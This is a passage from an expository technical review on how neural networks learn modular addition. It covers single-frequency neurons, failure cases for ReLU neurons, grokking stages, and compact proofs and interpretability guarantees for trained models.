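For p = 5, one possible start is u = v = (0.5, −1, −1, −1, −1) and w = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the pair (0, 0) activates the neuron, with an activation of 1. The right answer is 0, but the neuron gives candidate 0 a score of −1 and all the others a score of 0. Gradient flow reduces this error by simultaneously raising w[0] relative to the other output weights and lowering the activation.

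Let s be the activation and g the amount by which the other output weights exceed w[0]. Memana shows that

g² − (p/(2(p − 1))) · s²

stays constant. In the example it starts at 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. When s reaches zero, g is therefore still √0.375, or about 0.61, and the output weights have not recovered. The neuron is now inactive for every pair, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change again. They are frozen at u = v = (0, −1, −1, −1, −1) and w ≈ (−0.69, −0.08, −0.08, −0.08, −0.08).

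Each of these vectors is a constant plus a multiple of a one-hot vector, so every frequency still has the same share, 2/(p − 1), which is one half for p = 5.

The argument relies on strict inequalities, so it also holds for all starting weights in a small region around the example. Normally distributed starting weights fall into such a region with positive probability, but that probability is very small for large p. In this construction, only one pair is active at the start. The p sums u[x] + v[x] are independent and each is positive half the time, so at most one is positive with probability (p + 1)/2^p, which is 19% for p = 5 and about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ for p = 97. The result refutes a claim about almost all starting weights, but it does not show that this kind of failure is common.

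A neuron can also stay active without settling on one frequency. In an appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana reviewed and edited, Theorem A.1 describes a neuron that memorises a single entry of the table. Its activation for that pair grows without limit. The pairs that share one input with it have different answers, so training on them lowers the neuron's response to them until they are exactly on the border of activating it. The average loss falls only to (1 − 1/p²) log p, as if the network had learned one pair and were guessing on the rest. The frequency shares again tend to 2/(p − 1), and this too happens with positive probability.

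Theorems in the appendix extend the first kind of failure to smooth versions of ReLU that are exactly zero for negative inputs, and to ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size. They do not cover momentum, Adam or training on small batches.

The counterexample does not contradict the theorems of He and colleagues, which assume a squared activation. Tiny starting weights would not have prevented the failure, because the example's conditions involve only ratios between weights. In the equations above, the dying neuron's frequencies all start with equal amplitudes in each weight vector and a mismatch of 180°. A neuron with a squared activation would be at an unstable equilibrium there, and almost any small disturbance would let one frequency rotate into alignment and dominate. A ReLU neuron's activation reaches zero in a finite time, and after that a disturbance affects its training only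 if it is large enough to reactivate the neuron.

Morwani and colleagues' margin theorem is also unaffected, because it requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The question remains open for softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth approximation to ReLU. Both of Memana's mechanisms require a range of inputs on which the activation is exactly zero, but softplus is positive everywhere.

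## How a whole network acquires its frequencies

Even if every neuron settles on one frequency, the network can still lack some frequencies or have badly balanced phases. The equations for a single neuron leave out the other neurons, so under these equations, frequencies can only be distributed among neurons by chance.

With one-hot inputs, a prime modulus and independent random starting weights, each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies. In the 512-neuron network for p = 23, this random assignment covers all 11 frequencies many times over. It is less reliable in a narrow network. For p = 97, 288 neurons are enough to give each of the 48 frequencies six neurons, but a random draw would leave about 21 frequencies with fewer than six.

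Trained networks cover the frequencies more reliably than a random draw would. In Tian's networks of 512 neurons for p = 127, each of the 63 frequencies ended up with four or six neurons. If each neuron had kept a frequency drawn at random, about two frequencies per network would have had fewer than four. Neurons must therefore influence one another at some point in training.

### Dormant and active neurons

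*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this influence for networks that start with very small weights and train on the squared error. The neurons interact only through the residual, the target minus the network's current output. Neurons with tiny weights hardly change the residual, so they develop independently of one another. Kunin and colleagues call these neurons dormant and the others active.

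A dormant neuron's utility is the average, over all input pairs, of the dot product between its output and the residual. It measures how much the neuron would help to reduce the remaining error. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction of greater utility and grows.
2. The first dormant neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active.
3. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new residual for the dormant ones.

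The loss therefore stays on a plateau during the first step and drops in the third. With a squared activation, a neuron of size n and utility U (measured at size 1) grows at the rate 3n²U. If its direction has already settled, a neuron that starts at size n₀ takes a time of about 1/(3n₀U) to become active, so halving its starting size doubles this time.

For one-hot inputs, the utility at the start of training is (p − 1)/p times the average margin from the margin theorem. The first neurons to become active therefore tend to have a single frequency and aligned phases, like the best neurons in that theorem.

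### A template with three frequencies

To give the frequencies a definite order, Kunin and colleagues use a more general input than a one-hot vector. They choose a list of p numbers, called the template, and represent each integer x by the template shifted cyclically by x places. For inputs x and y, the network must output the template shifted by x + y places. A one-hot encoding is the special case in which the template has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

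Their example has p = 20 and a template made of three cosines, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The Fourier coefficients have sizes of 10, 5 and 2.5, so the cosines have amplitudes of 1, ½ and ¼. A frequency's contribution to the utility is proportional to the cube of its coefficient, because the template enters once through each input and once through the target. Learning a frequency lowers the loss by the square of its coefficient divided by p. Starting from a loss of 6.56, the formulas give:

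| Frequency | Coefficient | Drop in loss | Loss afterwards | Relative wait of an aligned neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.00 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 64 |

The last column compares neurons of equal starting size. In an experiment with 18 neurons, gradient descent learned the frequencies in this order, and a numerical run of the algorithm from the same starting weights followed it closely. The trained neurons formed one group per frequency, with different phases within each group.

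Theorem 5.2 gives the lowest loss that a group of neurons with one frequency can reach, and six neurons are enough to reach it. The construction in the proof has the same pattern of phases as the balanced six-neuron design for modular addition. A single neuron of frequency 1 would achieve at most a ninth of the first drop in loss, because it also produces eight unwanted waves. Kunin and colleagues therefore assume that a whole group becomes active at once, although their algorithm activates one neuron at a time. The theorem does not prove that training reaches the lowest loss.

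Two of the supporting claims are too strong. One is Theorem 5.1, which states that the utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency. A pure neuron of any frequency in the template is a local maximum, because moving a small amplitude δ to another frequency lowers the utility in proportion to δ² and raises it only in proportion to δ³. A neuron can therefore keep a weaker frequency if its starting amplitudes at that frequency are large enough relative to the others. In the example, frequency 3 would need amplitudes about eight times as large as those of frequency 1, so the conclusion about the order of learning still holds. That conclusion is less certain when the coefficients are nearly equal.

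The other claim is that active neurons never pick up new frequencies. However, their input weights can pick up three times their own frequency if the template contains that frequency, because the gradient includes products of three cosines. This effect disappears once the phases are balanced.

### Equal strengths and random order

With one-hot inputs, all non-zero frequencies have coefficients of size 1. They have the same utility and each reduces the loss by 1/p, so the order in which the network learns them depends on the starting weights, specifically the size and alignment of each frequency in each neuron. For p = 97, the loss would fall from 0.495 to zero in 48 equal drops of about 0.01. Several groups can become active at nearly the same time, so the drops may merge into a smooth curve.

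The residual still leads the network to learn every frequency. Once a group has learned a frequency, that frequency disappears from the residual, so it no longer contributes to the utility. Dormant neurons that were growing towards that frequency stop doing so, while their components at the missing frequencies continue to grow. Groups with different frequencies do not interfere with one another under the squared error, because their output waves are orthogonal.

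This explanation of how neurons divide up the frequencies is plausible, but it has not been proved for gradient descent on modular addition. Kunin and colleagues prove convergence of their algorithm to gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. For modular addition, they prove statements about the separate steps and compare the whole sequence with experiments. They also note that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepwise.

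### The limit of infinitely many neurons

*Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* extends Tian's algebra to infinitely many neurons and studies how gradient flow changes the distribution of their weights. According to its main result, Theorem 4.2, each sum potential, here averaged over the neurons, follows a downhill path unaffected by the others. The useful potentials would then approach 1 exponentially and the unwanted ones would approach 0, so the network would acquire all its frequencies in parallel.

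The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weights start from a standard normal distribution.
- Every potential is an average of products of an odd number of weights, at least three.
- The velocity field is symmetric under rotations and reflections, so rotating a neuron's list of weights rotates its direction of change in the same way.

The paper acknowledges that ordinary networks do not have this symmetry and suggests enforcing it through the architecture. But the second and third assumptions contradict each other. For modular addition, each product contains three weights, and its derivative contains products of two. A neuron's velocity therefore stays the same if all its weights change sign. The assumed symmetry requires the velocity to change sign too, so the velocity must be zero. A network that met the assumptions would not train, so the theorem cannot explain how real networks acquire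 their frequencies. Another of the paper's results, on a gradual loss of degrees of freedom during training, partly relies on the same assumptions.

The second part of He and colleagues' phase-alignment theorem explains why the phases are balanced in a network with infinitely many neurons. If the phases start out independent and uniformly random, they align within each neuron, while the input phases remain uniformly distributed across the neurons. They remain uniform because shifting every input phase by c and every output phase by 2c leaves the equations unchanged, so training favors no particular input phase. The unwanted waves that phases can cancel then average to zero. The theorem ignores interaction between neurons, so it covers only early training.

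### When part of the table is missing

The results so far assume the complete table, so they cannot describe grokking. Missing pairs also disturb the competition between frequencies.

To estimate this disturbance roughly, take a squared neuron that already has a single frequency and aligned phases, and suppose that training uses a random fraction f of the pairs. In the early gradient for its output weights, the random part is about √(4.5(1 − f)/(fp)) times as large as the useful part. For p = 23 and f = 0.75, this is about a quarter. The random part contains all frequencies, so the neuron picks up small amounts of the others.

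For a small fraction f, the number of pairs needed to keep this ratio constant grows as p, while the table grows as p². The estimate applies only to the gradient of one neuron at small weights and does not guarantee generalisation.

Tian proposed a broader theory of grokking in 2025. As He and colleagues summarise it, training passes through three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. The first corresponds to the kernel regime, and the distinction between the other two resembles that between dormant and active neurons.

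### A grokking run in three stages

He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, which they say resemble Tian's. They base their stages on measurements of a network's losses, phase mismatch, inverse participation ratio and weight norm. They trained the network for p = 23 on 75% of the pairs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2.0.

In the first stage, the network memorised the training pairs and its weights grew quickly. Test accuracy rose to about 70%, entirely because of the network's symmetry. Since the two inputs share weights, the scores for (x, y) and (y, x) are always identical, so the network also gave the right answer for every held-out pair whose mirror image was in the training set. The expected share of such pairs in the held-out set is 0.75 × 22/23, or 72%. The network failed completely on the remaining held-out pairs.

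The same symmetry explains the order of memorisation. If a pair and its mirror image are both in the training set, the network effectively trains on the same example twice. By about step 1,000, it had learned these pairs, but its accuracy on training pairs without a mirror image in the set, which it learned later, had dropped to zero. Test accuracy also fell, from about 5% to zero, because every held-out pair either is the mirror image of one of these unmatched training pairs or has no mirror image in the training set.

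The network developed Fourier structure even while it was memorising. By the end of this stage, at about step 2,200, the phases were roughly aligned and each neuron had begun to develop a dominant frequency, with noise at other frequencies. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution. The parallel with Tian's stages is loose here, because lazy learning would leave the features almost unchanged.

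In the second stage, the test loss fell sharply and the minor frequencies faded. The norm of the weights was still growing, which indicates that the network was still reducing its training loss. He and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, because only the dominant frequency contributes enough to the scores to keep growing despite the penalty.

The third stage began around step 10,000. The training loss was close to zero, so its gradient was weak and weight decay dominated. The weight norm fell, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

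These stages are observations, and none of He and colleagues' theorems covers them. The loss and weight decay acted together throughout the run, so the measurements show when the minor frequencies disappeared but not what removed them.

### Grokking without regularisation

Gromov had already observed grokking without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. The two experiments differ in several other respects:

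| | Gromov | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Square | ReLU |
| Input weights | Separate | Shared |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Optimiser | Full-batch gradient descent | AdamW |
| Share of the table used for training | 49% | 75% |
| Weight decay | None | 2.0 |

In Gromov's run, the network first fitted the training pairs while the test loss rose. The test loss peaked just before generalisation began, and the weight norms started to grow at about the same time. Gromov reports that the periodic structure in the weights formed only during grokking, after the network had overfitted. In He and colleagues' run, a noisy version of this structure was present by the end of memorisation.

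Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking on this task. Gromov's run partly matches the second stage described by He and colleagues, since in both cases the weights grew while the network began to generalise. It has no equivalent of their third stage, in which weight decay shrinks the weights. Without weight decay, the gradient of the loss must itself make the useful frequencies dominant.

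Gromov's explanation is that, beyond a certain point, the network can reduce its training loss further only by learning the right features. This requires some training loss to remain after accuracy reaches 100%, because gradient descent on the squared error stops when the loss is zero. A wide enough network can memorise the training set exactly, so the explanation cannot hold for every network. Gromov also observed runs where the training loss levelled off and the network never generalised.

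The explanation of grokking as a departure from the kernel regime is consistent with both experiments, because it does not require weight decay specifically. Gromov's network divides its output by the number of neurons, which lets features change even at very large width. The margin theorem is less helpful here because it concerns cross-entropy with a weak penalty. The alternating algorithm of Kunin and colleagues does not need weight decay either, but their analysis of addition uses the complete table, so there is no gap between training and test performance to explain.

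Gromov found that both regularisation and adaptive optimisers generally led to grokking after fewer passes through the data and from a smaller share of the table. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, appeared to play a major role. He could not determine precisely the smallest share needed, because training takes extremely long near the threshold. With about 20% of the table, he could not rule out that plain gradient descent would eventually generalise too. The required share fell as p increased, which is consistent with the amount of data needed growing more slowly than the table.

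## What exact weights add to reverse engineering

To find out how a network adds, Nanda and colleagues began with a trained transformer and worked out a description that fitted its weights and activations. Gromov instead wrote down weights that solve the task and then compared trained networks with them.

A description fitted to a trained network is about a real network, but it can leave steps unexplained. As Yip and colleagues point out, Nanda's group described the waves that enter and leave the hidden layer but not how the layer converts one into the other. Zhong's group ran the layer on every input, which confirmed that the conversion happens but didn't explain how. A formula leaves no such gaps, because every step from the inputs to the scores is algebra. However, a proof about the formula applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network matches the formula.

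### Telling memorising neurons from generalising ones

Doshi and colleagues used the formula as a standard for judging individual neurons. They trained a network of 500 neurons with squared activations for p = 97 on half the table, about 4,700 pairs. They replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones and used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The network got almost all the held-out pairs right and also reproduced almost all its training answers, including roughly 1,650 random ones.

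The neurons' inverse participation ratios (IPRs) fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Neurons that follow the formula have a high IPR, so Doshi and colleagues suspected that the high-IPR neurons did the addition and the low-IPR neurons stored the corrupted answers. To test this, they removed neurons one at a time in order of their IPR and tracked the network's accuracy:

| Removed first | Held-out pairs | Clean training pairs | Corrupted training pairs |
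|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR | Stays high | Stays high | Falls steadily |
| Highest IPR | Falls | Falls | Stays high |

Without the low-IPR neurons, accuracy on the whole training set levelled off at about 65%, which is the share of uncorrupted answers.

The ranking depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it without knowing which answers are corrupted. They do not need the full formula either, only the knowledge that the useful weights are periodic, which they can also discover by inspection. The formula shows that single-frequency neurons can compute the whole table, which gives a reason to expect that the remaining neurons will be sufficient.

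The IPR also revealed differences that accuracy alone would not show. With strong weight decay, the network gave the true answers for pairs whose answers had been corrupted, and hardly any low-IPR neurons remained. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation standardises each neuron's activations and multiplies them by a trainable factor. It could also stop the network from reproducing the corrupted answers, but the low-IPR neurons remained, and training only gave them smaller factors.

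### From a formula to a guarantee

If a network's weights are close enough to an exact solution, comparing the two sets of weights can replace running the network on every input to measure its accuracy. A full run is easy for 9,409 pairs but impossible for most real tasks.

In the balanced design with six squared neurons for each frequency, each neuron has an input between −2 and 2 and an output weight between −1 and 1. If every weight in a trained network is within ε of the corresponding cosine, the error in the output weight changes a neuron's contribution to a score by at most about 4ε, and the errors in the two input weights change it by at most about 8ε. Each score can therefore shift by up to about 12ε per neuron, and the gap between two scores by up to about 24ε per neuron.

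In the exact design, the right answer leads by slightly more than ½ per neuron. If 24ε is less than this margin, the trained network must be right on every pair. With the smaller terms included, ε = 0.02 is small enough to guarantee this for any odd p. Once the frequencies and phases are known, this check for p = 97 takes about 3,000 times fewer operations than running the network on the whole table.

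The guarantee is very conservative because it assumes that every deviation favours the same wrong answer, whereas in practice most deviations cancel. A neuron with just 1% of its power at other frequencies typically deviates from its cosine by about 0.07, so the check would fail for many networks that make no mistakes.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this kind of argument into a general method. A compact proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is essentially the number of steps the program takes. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long, while a program that always returns zero gives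 a short proof but a useless bound. Understanding the network should make it possible to find a short proof that guarantees high accuracy, so proof length and guaranteed accuracy together measure how good an explanation is.

### What a less complete explanation costs

Gross and colleagues tested the method on a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers without hidden layers and worked out by inspection how these solved it. The attention weight on a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so the largest number receives most of the attention, and the model then copies it to the output. The table gives the average guarantee for several proofs:

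| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about all numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder error estimate | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It works because a model of this type that is right on the simpler sequences must also be right on the longer mixtures of the same numbers. The later shortcuts rely on more of the explanation, which is only approximately true, so they lower the guarantee more. With one further simplification and the crudest error estimate, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted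 the explanation more closely.

Small errors are a serious problem when they pass through several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried replacing the embedding, query and key matrices separately with simplified versions. The worst-case error in the attention scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

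### Bounds for networks trained on groups

Yip and colleagues applied the method to the hidden layer of their modular addition model. They interpreted this layer as a sum of rectangles that approximates an integral, so they only had to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any point in a rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every x, y and j. A second term in the bound accounts for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

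This is how Yip and colleagues obtained their limits of 48% to 70% on the relative error, which are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The limits are so high because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they could not calculate this cancellation efficiently. The limits show that the integral describes the layer better than a constant output of zero. But they concern only the even half of ReLU and the size of the error in the layer's output, so they do not guarantee any particular accuracy.

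In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained accuracy guarantees for a related task. They trained 100 networks with one hidden ReLU layer to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. In their explanation, the weights of each neuron come from a small set of vectors that the permutations rearrange among themselves. Together, the neurons for all pairs of vectors in the set produce scores that depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, just as the useful wave for addition depends only on x + y − j.

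The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. By symmetry, the right answer has the same lead in this network for every input pair, so running it on one pair is enough to find the lead. The program then calculates how far the trained network's scores can be from the idealised ones and counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

| | Run every input | Vector sets | Cosets |
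|---|---|---|---|
| Average guaranteed accuracy | 100% | 50.4% | 0% |
| Average time | 2.20 s | 0.75 s | Not given |

The last column refers to an earlier explanation by Stander and co-authors, in which each neuron's input weights are constant on certain subsets of the permutations, called cosets. This explanation is largely correct, but it leaves many details of the weights unspecified. Because a proof based on it has to cover the worst case for all of those details, the proof guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks.

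The guarantees averaged 50.4% because the explanation based on vector sets guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to nothing for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did not follow the explanation. For the 55 networks that did, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues therefore learned from the failed proofs that their understanding had gaps, even though all 100 networks answered correctly. They warn, however, that a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may give a lower guarantee than necessary.

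### Predictions and targets for training theory

A description of a trained network strictly applies only to that network, but anyone can change a formula on paper and calculate the effect. In this way, the formulas predict which functions can replace ReLU without retraining and roughly how wide a network with random phases must be. Tian's equations also predicted how many neurons each frequency would need after a change to the loss.

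Exact solutions also give theories of training a specific result to explain, such as why the margin approaches its theoretical maximum. Edelman and colleagues hope that explaining why networks learn some algorithms will also help explain failures. For example, transformers trained on ordinary arithmetic do not, by default, learn an algorithm that works on kinds of examples they have not seen.

Formulas show what given weights compute, but they are less reliable for predicting what training will find. For example, closed-form weights exist for x³ + xy² + y, but ordinary training does not learn that polynomial. McCracken and colleagues present the small number of frequencies in deeper networks as a confirmed prediction of their theory, but the theory shows only that so few frequencies are enough, not that trained networks will use no more.

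### Does a trained network use the formula?

A network may solve a task accurately without using the known formula for it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests showed that they had consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics.

Yip and colleagues raise the same objection to Gromov's paper, which they think shows only that trained weights are roughly single-frequency, not that trained networks follow the formula. This is a little harsh, because Gromov also found that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. But neither result shows that the unwanted waves cancel, which the formula also requires. Later researchers supplied some of the missing evidence by measuring how the phases were spread and by replacing the inputs to trained neurons with fitted waves.

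*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes this distinction part of its definition of mechanistic interpretability. A valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make predictions that could turn out false. By this standard, closed-form weights are only a hypothesis about a trained network until someone compares them with its actual weights.

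Changing parts of a network and observing the effect is a common way to test hypotheses about how the network works, but it can be misleading. Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation this way and found nothing that contradicted it. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be true, and got similar results. They conclude that such tests can refute an explanation but are weaker evidence for it.

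Having many exact solutions complicates the comparison, because a network that does not match one may match another. McCracken and colleagues reply that the differences are matters of implementation, and compare the Clock and the Pizza to different machine code compiled from the same program. Treating the differences this way makes it easier to describe many networks at once, but a more general description leaves more of the weights undetermined. A description can be broadly right and still too vague to guarantee any accuracy, as the coset explanation was.

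Even small deviations from the formula can matter. The small secondary frequencies that Yip and colleagues found help with the pairs on which the Pizza performs poorly. In the experiment with corrupted labels, someone who tested only the held-out pairs could easily have dismissed the low-IPR neurons as noise, although the network needed them to reproduce about a third of its training answers. A compact proof avoids this mistake by using a worst-case bound for everything it leaves unexplained. The resulting guarantee can be far below the true accuracy, so Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

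### Beyond tasks chosen for their algebra

Researchers chose modular addition partly because its algebra was already well understood, so success there may not carry over to other tasks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures that humans can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise. It calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argues that reverse engineering would be intractable without it. Modular addition can only weakly support the conjecture, because humans understood the cosine algorithm long before anyone trained a network on the task.

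The same algebra makes modular addition and similar tasks useful for testing reverse-engineering methods. Two groups of researchers studied networks trained on permutations and proposed different explanations, one based on representations and the other on cosets. Wu and colleagues found both incomplete, even though the task has a complete mathematical description. If researchers can miss this much on a task they fully understand, they could miss as much on a task without a known solution and not notice.

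Some of the methods already work without an exact formula. Gross and colleagues had no closed-form weights for finding the largest of four numbers and relied on inspection. Language models are much harder to reverse engineer, so researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one layer of the model and then interpret its features, usually by labeling them based on the inputs that activate them. Two common types of simpler network are the sparse autoencoder, which reproduces a layer's activations using only a few active features at a time, and the transcoder, which reproduces a hidden layer's output from its input.

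Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate guaranteed limits on how much an imitation of a layer can differ from the original. The limits hold for every input in a region around a sentence, built by replacing its words with synonyms. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. Direct searches for inputs with a large gap also found larger differences in the later layers, so loose proofs cannot be the only reason for the growth.

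Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 for every input in the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

These guarantees cover one layer at a time because the available proof methods cannot yet handle a whole language model. Researchers can compare a network trained on modular addition with weights that provably solve the task, but for a language model they compare one trained network with another. A small gap between those two networks shows that they agree, but not that the feature labels are correct.

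*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies similar limits. An analysis may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others, and most methods for tracing computations explain only a single output token. The survey concludes that a clear gap remains between explaining a model's mechanisms and guaranteeing its safety.

Yip and colleagues think parts of their approach could transfer to other hidden layers, even where no closed formula is available. For example, one could approximate each layer by the first few terms of a Fourier series and combine the results into formulas for selected neurons. They expect this to work best in areas where Fourier analysis is already important, such as signal processing. But their own analysis took a lot of manual work and mathematical exploration, and they say the approach will need automated tools before it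 is useful in practice.
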